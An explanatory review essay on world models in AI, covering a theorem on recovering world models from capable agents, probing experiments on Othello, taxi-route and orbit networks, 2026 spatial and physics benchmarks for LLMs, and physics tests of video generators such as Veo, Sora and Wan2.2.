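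The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best that any agent could achieve, so δ is its maximum failure rate relative to the best. Let p be the true probability that a given action leads from one given state to another. The theorem states that one can work out an estimate p̂ purely from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

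|p̂ − p| ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For an agent with δ = 0.1 and a depth of n = 101, the estimate of a true probability of 0.7 is within 0.07 of the true value. At a depth of 10,001, it is within 0.007. The table of all these probabilities is a world model in the reinforcement learning sense, so anyone who can question a sufficiently capable agent can extract one from the agent's answers.

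The method is a series of bets. Suppose a robot releases a block on top of a tower, and the block stays put with probability 0.7. An experimenter who doesn't know this figure lets the robot either press a left-hand button and then try to see the block stay in at most six of ten releases, or press a right-hand button and try to see it stay in more than six. The right-hand bet wins 65% of the time, so a good agent presses right. When she raises the number from six to seven, the left-hand bet wins about 62% of the time, so the agent switches to the left. The switch shows that seven is the median number of successes, so the probability must be near 0.7. More releases give a finer estimate. She can repeat the procedure for every state, action and result.

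Richens and colleagues also tried this on trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

A second theorem partly supports Brooks. An agent whose only goal is the immediate result of its next action can be optimal without revealing anything about the probabilities. It must pick the best action, but it doesn't need to estimate how likely that action is to work. Richens and colleagues conclude that a world model becomes necessary only for goals with several steps. Hassabis had in mind planning for such goals, so the result supports his claim that long-term planning needs predictions.

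### What the theorem leaves out

The bets are arguably not ordinary goals. Asking an agent to choose between "at most six" and "more than six" is close to asking it for the probability, so it is unsurprising that a good agent knows the answer. This is clear in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026), which extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see the full state. In its proof, the best agent only has to understand which bet is likelier to win, and it moves mostly at random after its opening choice. Still, practical goals can have the same form. In an example from Richens and colleagues, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine itself or fetch an engineer, and to choose well it has to weigh the chances of each.

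Cifuentes names two conditions that matter more for real assistants, which see the world through cameras and text and usually have deadlines. His result depends on goals about the true state of the world. An agent whose goal is only to observe certain things may succeed without knowing that state. The result may also fail if the agent has to hurry, because moving at random is then no longer the best policy.

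The theorem also applies only to agents that are competent at every goal up to a given depth. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that an imperfect agent whose choices depend only on the current state and goal will fall below any fixed standard on some sufficiently long goal. They therefore measure an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. An agent that does well at goals that depend on a single step, such as logging in to a website, must have a good estimate for that step, but may be quite wrong about things its plans never involve. Even the original theorem gives only a weak guarantee about rare events. For a probability of 0.01, with the same agent at a depth of 101, the permitted error is about 0.015, so the agent could do well on average and still fail to distinguish a one-in-a-hundred disaster from an impossible one.

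The result also does not fully support Hassabis's view, for two reasons. First, Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's choices contain the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses that information to imagine trajectories. Second, an agent can pursue new goals in a familiar environment without knowing which of two simultaneous features causes the other. Their paper cites an earlier proof, by Richens and Everitt, that an agent needs causal knowledge to adapt when its environment changes. AGI would surely have to adapt to such changes, so the earlier proof better supports including "causality" in his definition.

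The theorem matters to the dispute about language models mainly because it applies to any agent, whatever its design or training. If an LLM agent could reliably achieve a wide range of long goals in some environment, it would already contain a model of that environment, even if nobody had built one in. Richens and colleagues suggest that foundation models may have acquired some of their unexpected abilities by learning such models. The theorem therefore supports Hassabis's view that AGI needs a world model, but gives no reason to think that engineers must add one to an LLM. An LLM agent that failed at long tasks might still have a world model, because it could predict well but plan badly. Researchers have to test what language models represent and predict to find out whether they have world models.

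## Do language models lack a world model?

Hassabis's argument depends most on a premise he did not state at Davos, that present LLMs predict the results of actions too poorly to support long plans. People who accept this premise can mean different things by it. Some think an LLM contains no model of the world, only statistics about which words follow which. Others think it contains a model that is accurate on some subjects and wrong or missing on others. An LLM might also contain a fairly good model but fail to use it reliably when planning.

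Each case calls for a different fix. If LLMs have no world model, someone has to build one and connect it. If their world model is patchy, more varied training data, such as video and records of robots at work, might fill the gaps. But if they have a world model and use it unreliably, a second one could also go unused.

### A board inside the network

In the board game Othello, two players take turns to place discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A transcript lists only the squares played, so a reader has to work out the colours.

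Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT model on 20 million transcripts of random legal games of Othello. The model had 60 tokens, one for each playable square, and was never given the board or the rules. After training, its top prediction in new games was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorization can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from the training data.

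The researchers used probes to find out whether the network kept track of the board. A probe is a small classifier trained to extract a given fact from a network's internal activity, in this case whether a square is empty, black or white. The simplest kind, a linear probe, adds up the activity with fixed weights, and it got at least 20% of squares wrong. A slightly more complex probe got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer. The same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on an untrained network, so most of the information came from training.

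Information can be present in a network without affecting its output, so Li and colleagues altered the network's internal board to see whether its predictions would change. They adjusted the network's activity until the probe's reading changed to a different colour for one square, let the network finish its calculation, and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions from legal play, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the predictions made before the change. Over another 1,000 positions that no legal game could reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The second set is the stronger test because the network could not have been trained on those positions.

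Othello-GPT learned the way language models do, by predicting the next token, though it is not a language model in the ordinary sense. It is a counterexample to the general claim that such training can produce only statistics about sequences.

### What a probe can and cannot show

Li and colleagues concluded that the network did not store the board in a simple linear form. A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that it did. The network represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. They could change its predictions with simple arithmetic on that representation. So a probe may fail because researchers are looking for the wrong description of something the network does represent.

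A successful probe can also mislead. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for a geographic map inside Llama 2, a family of LLMs from Meta. They ran the names of 39,585 places through the network and trained a linear probe to predict each place's latitude and longitude. On names the probe had not seen, the score for the largest model was 0.911, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than guessing the average. The score was 0.864 for places in the United States, 0.835 for the years in which historical figures died, and only 0.359 for places in New York City, probably because most of those places are obscure.

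The map may come from the probe rather than the network. Suppose the network represents only that Lyon is in France and Osaka is in Japan. A probe trained on the true coordinates can learn where France is, put every French town in the middle of it, and score well. To check for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the probe's training. On an error scale where random guessing gives 0.5, the average error for places in those countries rose from 0.071 to 0.164. The probe tended to put a missing country in the right direction but the wrong spot. They took this as weak evidence that the network has its own geometry and that the probe had memorized how to convert it into degrees.

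A probe also can't show that a network uses the information it contains. To test that, researchers have to intervene on the network's internal activity, as Li and colleagues did. Gurnee and Tegmark set a single "time neuron" in the smallest Llama 2 to different fixed values, which changed the decade the model predicted for a famous song, film and book. This is good evidence that the model uses the neuron for dates, though it comes from only three prompts.

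Even a perfect map would leave most of the question unanswered. On the scale Mitchell describes, a map ranks below an orrery because it doesn't show where anything will be later. Gurnee and Tegmark call their findings basic ingredients of a world model, and say they do not amount to a dynamic causal model. Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board does change with every move, but Othello is far simpler than the real world.

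### Good directions from an impossible map

Legal moves are weaker evidence of a world model than they seem. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, played until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without seeing the board, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full. They argue that researchers should test longer sequences, since two different situations may allow the same next move and differ in which moves they allow only several moves later.

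Their main experiment used taxi journeys in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and then a list of compass directions. One network learned from shortest routes, a second from shortest routes on maps with street lengths slightly altered to imitate traffic, and a third from random wandering. All three did very well by the usual standards. Nearly every predicted turn was legal, between 96% and 99% of journeys were valid, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible.

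Vafa and colleagues then tested the networks on pairs of different routes that reached the same corner with the same destination. The same moves are possible after either route, so a network with a coherent map should allow the same continuations for both. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 and the one trained on random wandering scored 0.50.

They also tried to draw the map implied by the second network's journeys. It had streets pointing in physically impossible directions and flyovers crossing above other streets. Occasional slips didn't seem to be the cause, because when Vafa and colleagues added random errors to correct journeys at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

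Detours hurt performance the most. At each turn, there was some chance that the researchers would override the network and send the taxi down the legal street the network ranked lowest. For the network trained on shortest routes, the share of valid journeys fell from 99% to 66% when that chance was 1%, and to 6% when it was 10%.

The experiment is now often cited as evidence against LLMs. In an August 2026 feature, Jiang used it to explain why chatbots struggle with maps, arguing that a language model has only verbal descriptions of journeys and no mental map. A month later, a re-examination of one of the networks considerably changed what the experiment appeared to show.

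### The network that lost its place

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the network trained on random wandering and found an accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, when the taxi was there, they could identify its location from the network's internal activity at least 90% of the time. To test whether the network used this information, they edited its internal representation of the taxi's position, moving the taxi to a different corner beside the destination. For 94.0% of the intersections they could test, the network gave the right turn from the new corner in more than half of the trials.

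The network also represented streets. When Beckmann and colleagues inserted the representation of one intersection and fed in a move, the representation of the correct next intersection grew the most for 76.6% of streets and was among the five that grew most for 93.3%. They found a separate representation of the direction to the destination. Without it, the network still chose legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations.

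This network's journeys implied flyovers because it sometimes picked turns that were legal at another intersection but not where the taxi was. Its representations of more than 4,500 intersections overlap in a fairly small space. The signal for the taxi's true position is normally strong enough to stand out, but it weakens when a journey has gone on for a long time and the destination is still far away. Journeys in training began about 9 moves from their destination, compared with a median of 32 in the test behind the map. When the signal is weak, the representation of another intersection can become the strongest, and the network picks a turn based on that intersection instead.

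Beckmann and colleagues confirmed the explanation by adding the correct position signal after every move. The share of journeys with no illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the success rate on their version of the detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. The stronger signal solved only part of the problem, as more than a quarter of the detour journeys still failed.

The network that collapsed after a few detours was the one trained on shortest routes. It also has a poor map by the new measure, which is consistent with the original study.

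| Test | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random wandering |
|---|---|---|
| Valid journeys without detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid journeys, 10% chance of a forced turn | 6% | 100% |
| Valid journeys, 75% chance of a forced turn | 0% | 51% |
| Same continuations from the same corner (1 is perfect) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Intersections readable with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 99.6% |

The last row comes from Beckmann and colleagues and the others from Vafa and colleagues. The row on intersections is hard to reconcile with another of the 2024 results, in which a probe located the taxi correctly 91% of the time in the network trained on shortest routes. The most likely reason is that the 91% is an average over journeys, which a few busy intersections dominate, while the newer figure counts every intersection equally.

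Two networks from the same study therefore have different problems. The one trained on shortest routes has a patchy map, and the one trained on random wandering has a good map that it uses unreliably. Their outputs looked equally good until they were forced to take a detour. Random wandering shows a network many ways into and out of each corner, and Beckmann and colleagues think the training data mattered most. Design also helped: Teoh, Tomar and colleagues repeated the taxi experiment in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) and found that networks with more layers did substantially better. They also had a network predict both its own next latent state and the next token. In Beckmann and colleagues' tests, this raised the share of streets that a probe could recover from 81.9% to 94.8%.

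### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A taxi map says which moves are possible but not why anything moves. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, turned to planets, where the underlying cause is well known. In the 17th century Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained them with a force,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Kepler's ellipses predict where a planet will be. Newton's law also covers falling apples and rockets.

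Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on a planet, using some examples of that force. It did badly, although a network that already worked out orbits from forces should have needed very little help. A program that searches for the formula behind a set of numbers found a different absurd law in its predictions for each of five samples. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which leaves out distance. The same search found Newton's law every time when the predictions came from a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

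In the same paper, Vafa and colleagues returned to Othello and trained sequence models further to report the whole board. The reported board was often wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The models seemed to have recovered just enough of the board for the task they were first trained on.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure with planets to Vafa and colleagues' decision to divide each coordinate into 7,000 bins and give every bin its own token. At the start of training, the network treated neighbouring bins as no more related than distant ones, and even after training its map of space was imprecise. Without being able to measure distance, it couldn't find a law that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues instead fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training so that the network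 learned to cope with its own small errors.

The network then predicted orbits well, but what it had learned depended on how many past positions it could use. When Liu and colleagues let it use the last 100, it represented the size and shape of Kepler's ellipse almost perfectly and Newton's gravitational force only roughly. When they let it use just the last two, which are enough to give a position and a velocity, the reverse was true.

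The Kepler version was better at predicting many steps ahead, because fitting a curve to 100 points is less sensitive to noise. A lab that selected for accuracy would therefore have kept the shallower model, which suggests that better prediction doesn't always lead to deeper understanding. An ellipse fitted to the past can't show what would happen if the sun were suddenly five per cent heavier, which is Mitchell's test for the richest kind of world model. An agent needs such answers to plan something new. I think these two papers are the best support for Hassabis's insistence on causality, though they concern a single toy problem.

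### From small networks to frontier LLMs

The taxi and orbit networks trained only on turns and positions. A frontier LLM has trained on street guides, physics textbooks and the source code of simulators, so the absence of Newton's law in a small network is no evidence that GPT-6 lacks it. The small experiments show that next-token prediction can produce an internal model that drives the output, as in Othello-GPT, but also that a network can predict almost perfectly without a good one, as in the network trained on shortest routes. Researchers have to test an LLM directly to find out which has happened in it.

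In their 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues tested three leading models of the time (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each received 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun, with the true size of the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the rest. The prompt did not mention that the numbers were forces. Across five solar systems, most of the answers were poor. Any of these models could have recited the inverse-square law, so they failed to apply knowledge they had. The 2024 paper found something similar in GPT-4, which solved every fully specified seating puzzle but scored only 0.21 on a test of whether it allowed the same continuations after two sets of clues with the same meaning. These models are now well out of date, and neither result shows what current ones can do.

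### Spatial and physical reasoning in 2026

*TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful recent scores because it covers some of the strongest models available in November 2026. The test has 125 types of spatial puzzle in a web browser. In one, the player has to get a sofa round the corner of a corridor, and can move it back and turn it when it gets stuck. The scores are percentages of puzzles solved.

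| Ability | Humans | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing how objects are arranged | 97.3 | 72.0 | 62.7 | 58.7 |
| Rotating or folding objects mentally | 92.0 | 85.3 | 74.7 | 52.0 |
| Moving objects and correcting errors | 93.3 | 85.3 | 64.0 | 66.7 |
| Planning several steps ahead | 93.3 | 76.0 | 70.7 | 64.0 |
| Following objects over time | 94.7 | 52.0 | 54.7 | 48.0 |
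| All puzzles | 94.1 | 74.1 | 65.3 | 57.9 |

A system with no model of space could hardly solve three-quarters of these. GPT-6 Astra comes close to people at mental rotation and folding, the tasks in the table that seem to need the most imagination. It does much worse at following objects through a series of frames. According to Ding and colleagues, the strongest models fail mostly because they misread the screenshot. Much of the gap therefore comes from errors in perception, which a better predictor of what happens next would not fix.

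The models are also less consistent than people. Humans solved all three versions of a puzzle 84.8% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 58.4% of the time. Ding and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on solved examples, which raised its score from 1.6% to 33.1%. Its score on a separate test that uses videos of real rooms also rose by 9.9 points.

Other spatial tests show wider gaps between humans and models, but they used older or smaller models. On *SpaceCast-Bench* (2026), which tests predictions about space, humans scored 87.2% and the best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 58.0%. Random guessing would score 25.9%. *Show, Don't Tell* (2026) put GPT-5.4 at 61 and humans at 88, and found the widest gap, 51 points, in questions about how a scene looks from another viewpoint. Both tests probably understate what the models of December 2026 can do.

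Language models' scores on physics vary widely with the subject. *CaveBench* (2026) tests abductive reasoning, or finding the best explanation for a set of observations, which is closer to Hassabis's interest in causes than the spatial tests are. It uses 20 pieces of apparatus from mechanics, heat, electromagnetism, sound and optics. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 100% on six of them and only 10% on two others, one in acoustics and one in optics. It averaged 71%, compared with about 22% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Each apparatus appears to have had only ten trials, so the individual figures are rough. But chance alone would not produce a spread from 10% to 100%, and the spread fits a world model that covers some parts of physics much better than others.

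Gemini 3.6 Flash had the highest mean score, about 0.50, of six models on *TriPhysBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning for agents that act in the world. GPT-5.5 beat it on problems that depend on measurements, but not on those that depend on background knowledge.

### Knowledge that goes unused

A correct answer doesn't always come from the mental picture of the scene that a person would use. *Spatial-IQ* (2026) breaks the task of counting stacked objects into nine simpler ones, such as finding the objects' edges and working out what is hidden behind them. The best models often counted correctly but failed the simpler tasks that counting was supposed to depend on. They may have found a shortcut, or they may do the simpler steps in a way that the questions don't detect.

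*Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) examines whether a model that can report a spatial fact correctly can also rely on it in later steps. Its title suggests that often it cannot. Beckmann and colleagues cite a similar finding by Lepori and colleagues (2026) that language models can form a representation from the text they are given and still fail to use it when a task requires it.

*PhysMent* (2026) comes close to testing Hassabis's remedy, because it gave LLMs a physics simulator, an accurate external world model they could consult. GPT-5.5's best score was still only 51.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 66.7%. Most models scored below 40% on hard problems that involved a single physical idea, which the paper attributes to imprecise use of the simulator over many steps rather than to difficult concepts. DeepSeek R1 relied more than the others on what it had learned in training, and less on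 the simulator's results. Newer models may use such tools much better, but the results show that an LLM with a world model attached also has to learn when to consult it, what to simulate and how to use the results.

### LLMs as predictors of what actions will do

Researchers have also asked LLMs to do the job of a world model outright. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) defines a language world model as a text generator that computes

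next observation = f(instructions, observations so far, actions so far)

where the actions include the one the agent is about to take. If the action is a command typed into a terminal, the model has to predict the text that the computer will print. If it is a tap on a phone, the model predicts a written description of the next screen. This is the reinforcement learning definition of a world model with observations in place of states, and the model still works by predicting tokens. An agent can use it to try out several clicks in imagination before making one.

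LLMs are reasonably good at predicting a single step ahead. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey from June 2026, reports that models that operate computers can identify the next state fairly reliably but do much worse at planning a whole procedure. The survey also describes ENACT, a test set in physical environments, in which frontier models were close to chance at predicting several steps ahead while humans remained highly accurate. *WMLLM* (2026) similarly describes strong predictions over short periods and limited consistency over long ones.

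Small errors compound over many steps in any world model, so poor long-range predictions don't prove that an LLM has a separate defect in planning.

Models also handle some kinds of change worse than others. In an earlier test based on text games, which the survey also describes, strong models had particular trouble with arithmetic and with changes that happen without anyone acting, such as a pan that keeps heating after the cook walks away. Text about cooking seldom gives the pan's temperature minute by minute, so one would expect the second weakness in a model that learned mainly from writing.

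Further training narrows the gap. One of the survey's most consistent findings is that LLMs trained to predict the results of actions do far better than LLMs merely prompted to do so. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* gives a plausible reason. Ordinary text contains many partial accounts of actions and their results, so a model trained on next-token prediction learns a mixture of partial predictors, which training on records of real interactions can then improve. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) describes a model trained in this way to predict the meaning of the next state rather than its exact wording. When the next event is a customer's reply, the model considers several possible replies before choosing one.

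### Patchy, and not what Hassabis denied

The evidence shows that LLMs contain some model of the world. It best fits a patchy model, because performance varies so much between subjects and improves with the right training data. LLMs also use what they have learned unreliably, which accounts for some failures that look like ignorance. Gaps in the model are hard to distinguish from unreliable use in a frontier LLM, because nobody has mapped the inside of one as thoroughly as Beckmann and colleagues mapped the taxi network.

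Hassabis's remarks are compatible with this. He did not say at Davos that LLMs have no world model, and he had told Fry that language contains more about the world than people expected. His phrase "jagged intelligence" describes the *CaveBench* scores quite well. The claim in the summary of his CNBC interview that LLMs "lack an understanding of the physical world" is too strong if taken literally.

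He was also right that long plans are harder for these systems than short ones, at least in physical settings, although much of the evidence comes from models that newer ones outperform. The results give less support to the idea that the remedy must be a separate component. More training of the same network made small models better at spatial puzzles and LLMs better at predicting the results of actions. The theorem of Richens and colleagues doesn't require a separate component either.

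## Does a video model that makes realistic scenes understand physics?

Video records much about how objects move that text leaves out. Hassabis called Google's video generator, Veo, a step towards a world model. He told Kantrowitz that a model able to generate 10 or 20 seconds of a realistic scene is "sort of a model of the physical world", since "one way to exhibit understanding is to be able to generate it". But he immediately added that the scene only had to satisfy the human eye, and that Veo was "not completely accurate from a physics point of view". Google meant to improve that accuracy.

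He had sounded more excited in 2025, after the release of Veo 3. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind CEO Demis Hassabi says world models are making progress* quotes a post in which he called its modelling of intuitive physics "kind of mindblowing". On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he explained that he had written physics engines for games early in his career and knew how painful it is to program a liquid, yet Veo could show one being squeezed in a hydraulic press after learning only from videos. He presumed that it had extracted "some underlying structure" in how materials behave. He said that predicting the next frames coherently was "a form of understanding", though not a deep philosophical one.

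This claim is modest and testable. A video model might have learned how objects behave or how their behaviour usually looks on film.

### From noise to video

Veo and most of its rivals are diffusion models. *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual design, which it takes from OpenAI's video generator Sora. One network compresses the video. *K2V* (O'Mahony, Olmeda Reino and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed explanation of Wan2.2, an open model that compresses a five-second clip of 81 frames into 21 latent frames. Each latent frame after the first represents four real ones.

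A second network learns to remove noise. During training, a program takes a compressed clip x and mixes it with random noise ε:

z = a·x + b·ε

The numbers a and b set how noisy the mixture is. The network receives z and predicts ε, and its loss is the average squared difference between its prediction and the real noise. With little noise, the network only has to correct details, but with a lot, it has to infer from faint traces what the scene contains and how it unfolds. To make a new video, the program starts from pure noise and uses the network to remove a little at a time until the clip is clean. The first network then decompresses the clip. Attention connects every part of every frame, so the network processes the beginning and end of the clip together.

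A text description goes in as an extra input. For a starting image, the program puts the image in the first frame, fills the other frames with grey, and adds a mask that marks which frames are real. The model then produces a sample from

p(rest of the clip | first image, text)

Training a video model to remove noise could well teach it regularities of motion. If noise hides a thrown ball in the middle of a clip, a network that has learned the shape of a throw will restore the ball more accurately than one that hasn't. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp et al., 2025) compares this with the way language models learn grammar just by predicting text. It also gives the main argument on the other side, that a model that only watches can't intervene, as a child does with a toy. Such a model might learn that umbrellas and wet pavements appear together without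 learning that rain explains both. The training loss probably also does little to correct errors that affect few pixels, such as a small ball bouncing slightly too high.

O'Mahony and colleagues suggest that long chains of events are a further obstacle. Where a domino ends up, for example, depends on a series of earlier events, each dependent on the one before. They cite a theoretical result that a diffusion model working on a whole clip at once can follow only as many dependent steps as its network has layers, however long the clip.

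Even with perfect physics, a model of this kind would not yet be a tool for planning, because the formula has no term for an action. A user can describe an action in the text, such as "a finger pushes the cup", but the words don't specify the force and may reveal the result. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that when an apple falls in a generated video, the model may have worked out the dynamics or simply followed the prompt. An agent also can't watch the first second and then choose its next move, because the model generates the whole clip at once. Google DeepMind's Genie, by contrast, accepts actions as input while it generates.

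### Twelve attempts at each task

The best evidence for Hassabis's argument comes from his own company. For *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) generated 18,384 videos with Veo 3 and its predecessor, Veo 2. They judged the results by eye on 62 tasks and measured them on seven others. Each prompt was a starting image and an instruction, and Veo 3 had no special training for the tasks. They ran each of the 62 tasks twelve times and counted the successes.

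| Task | Successes out of 12 |
|---|---|
| A polished metal sphere rolls through a room with correct reflections | 12 |
| A hand releases a rock in water | 10 |
| A hand releases a bottle cap in water | 7 |
| Objects fall on Earth, with air resistance | 6 |
| Objects fall on the Moon | 6 |
| A Bunsen burner heats a material | 3 |

Nobody programmed buoyancy or reflection into Veo, so it had learned something about both. Most of its successes involved light, and fewer involved heat or air. A typical physics task used twelve attempts on a single image, which gives only a rough idea of how Veo would do with other objects or scenes.

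In one task, a person had to get a walnut out of an aquarium. The person succeeded with a tool in 11 of the 12 videos, but the tool avoided passing through the glass in only one. Scoring the videos by whether the tool avoided passing through the glass, rather than by whether the walnut came out, would lower the score from 92% to 8%.

In 5 × 5 mazes, where a red dot has to reach a green one without crossing a wall, Veo 3 found a valid route within ten attempts 78% of the time, compared with 14% for Veo 2. Allowing ten attempts is reasonable for a maze, because a program can check each route and discard the bad ones. It is less useful for predicting whether a falling glass will break, because nobody can tell which video is correct until the glass has landed.

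Wiedemer and colleagues didn't include physics among their seven measured tasks, saying other benchmarks already covered it, but they do list failures. A falling glass hit the floor, stayed whole and righted itself. Two colliding objects paused on impact, and then an invisible force pushed them together. When the researchers drew arrows on balls to show which way each should move, Veo 3 couldn't follow them consistently. This matters for planning because an arrow is close to an action.

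It is also unclear whether the physics came from Veo. Google's service uses a language model to rewrite each prompt before Veo receives it. The researchers checked that Gemini 2.5 Pro alone couldn't reliably solve the mazes, the symmetry puzzles or a robot navigation task from the image, but they report no such check for buoyancy or falling objects. A rewritten prompt might have included the fact that the rock sinks.

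### Generated futures beside filmed ones

Motamed and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested video models with footage of real experiments instead of relying on a viewer's judgement. For their benchmark, Physics-IQ, they filmed 66 physical experiments from three angles, twice each, which made 396 eight-second videos. Some experiments were deliberately unusual, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. A model received either the first three seconds of a video or a single frame, usually with a description that didn't reveal the outcome, and had to generate the next five seconds.

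The score compares the generated and filmed clips on where things move, when they move, how much they move, and how far the pixels differ. The simplest measure is

overlap = area where both clips show movement / area where either does

If a ball crosses 100 patches of the picture in each clip and the two paths share 50, they cover 150 in total, so the overlap is 50/150, or 0.33. Two real takes of the same experiment had an average overlap of only 0.678, because a real ball never rolls exactly the same way twice. The researchers therefore set 100 as the score for one real take compared with the other.

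The best model in January 2025, Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5. Sora scored lowest, at 10.0, although its videos looked the most real. When Gemini 1.5 Pro had to pick out the generated video from a pair, it was right only 55.6% of the time for Sora, barely better than guessing. Another model, Runway Gen 3, made a video in which each frame is convincing but the sequence is impossible. A burning match goes down into a glass of water, and a candle appears from nowhere and catches light.

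Sora scored low partly because it often cut to another shot or moved the camera. The benchmark penalizes both heavily, though neither is a physics error. Motamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between the models' realism and their physics scores, but they compared only eight model versions, too few to rule one out.

All these models and the first version of the test are now outdated. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) audited the test in *Physics-IQ Verified* and found that 69 of the 198 test videos had unclear prompts and 59 contained movement unrelated to the experiment. In one scene, a rubber duck sits on a table. Given the original description, Wan2.2 showed a hand coming in and touching the duck, which breaks no law of physics. Clearer prompts raised Sora 2's score from 15.7 to 26.5, largely by stopping unwanted camera movement. The ranking of the six models they tested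 also changed considerably.

O'Mahony and colleagues give the most recent scores on the corrected test, from autumn 2026. Each model had one attempt per scene.

| System | Physics-IQ Verified score |
|---|---|
| Sora 2 | 26.5 |
| Wan2.2 (14 billion parameters) | 32.2 |
| Grok Imagine Video | 34.8 |
| Cosmos3-Super | 42.7 |
| Odyssey 3 Pro | 50.0 |
| FLUX 3 [large] | 51.1 |
| K2V with Wan2.2 | 55.0 |
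| Second take of the real experiment | 100 |

The newest models do much better than those of a year earlier, but they still score only about half as high as a real second take would. Veo isn't in the comparison, so these scores don't show how accurate Google's current model is. The scoring has also changed, so comparing 55.0 with 29.5 doesn't measure progress since 2025.

A score may not stay valid for long, either. Sora 2 scored 40.6 in a single run in October 2025 but about 16 on the same prompts that December and again in April 2026, probably because OpenAI changed the service. Rädsch and colleagues also acknowledge that a physically possible video can lose points for differing from what was filmed, and that the test doesn't check whether energy or momentum is conserved.

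### A language model that plans the physics

The top system in the table, K2V, uses an ordinary video model, Wan2.2. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a language model that can also read images, takes the first frame and reasons in words about the next five seconds. It directs an image editor to draw the important moments, checks each picture, and gives it a time. Wan2.2 then fills in the movement between the pictures. This raised Wan2.2's score from 32.2 to 55.0 without further training.

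The language model took less than ten seconds on a motionless duck and more than five minutes on a row of dominoes with a gap, because it had to predict whether the falling dominoes would reach across it. It also made mistakes, such as classifying a visibly unbalanced stack of blocks as stable.

Some of the improvement has little to do with physics. On the central camera angle, about 4 of the 56 points came from repeating pictures and freezing the video when the plan included no motion, which stopped Wan2.2 from adding any. Even so, the result counts against the idea that language models supply the words and video models supply the physics, because here a language model predicted what would happen next better than the video model did.

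The video model also had weaknesses. When O'Mahony and colleagues gave a smaller version of Wan2.2 six real frames from the filmed experiment, it scored 67.4, well short of 100. In K2V's videos, balls sometimes rolled along a curve between two correct positions, although nothing pushed them sideways.

### Unfamiliar speeds

Nobody outside a company knows exactly what its video model was trained on, so a correct video of a falling rock may be close to one in the training data. Kang and colleagues removed this uncertainty by training models from scratch on simulated videos of coloured balls. The balls rolled at constant speed, collided or fell in a curve. Each model received three frames, enough to work out the speed, and had to generate the rest.

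Video models trained on as many as 3 million videos failed to learn that a ball left alone keeps its speed. For rolling balls whose speeds and sizes lay within the training range, a model with 310 million parameters, trained on 3 million videos, had an average speed error of 0.012, close to the 0.010 error from measuring speed in the true videos. Outside the range, its error was 0.427, about 36 times as large. More training videos didn't bring the error close to the within-range level. A medium-sized model's error on unfamiliar cases was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

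The models seemed to copy the most similar training example. After training on fast balls that moved in both directions, a model could make a slow ball turn round for no reason. After training on red balls and blue squares, it could turn a red square into a ball. In tests that set one property against another, colour had the most influence on which example the models copied, followed by size, speed and then shape, even though colour doesn't affect how an object moves.

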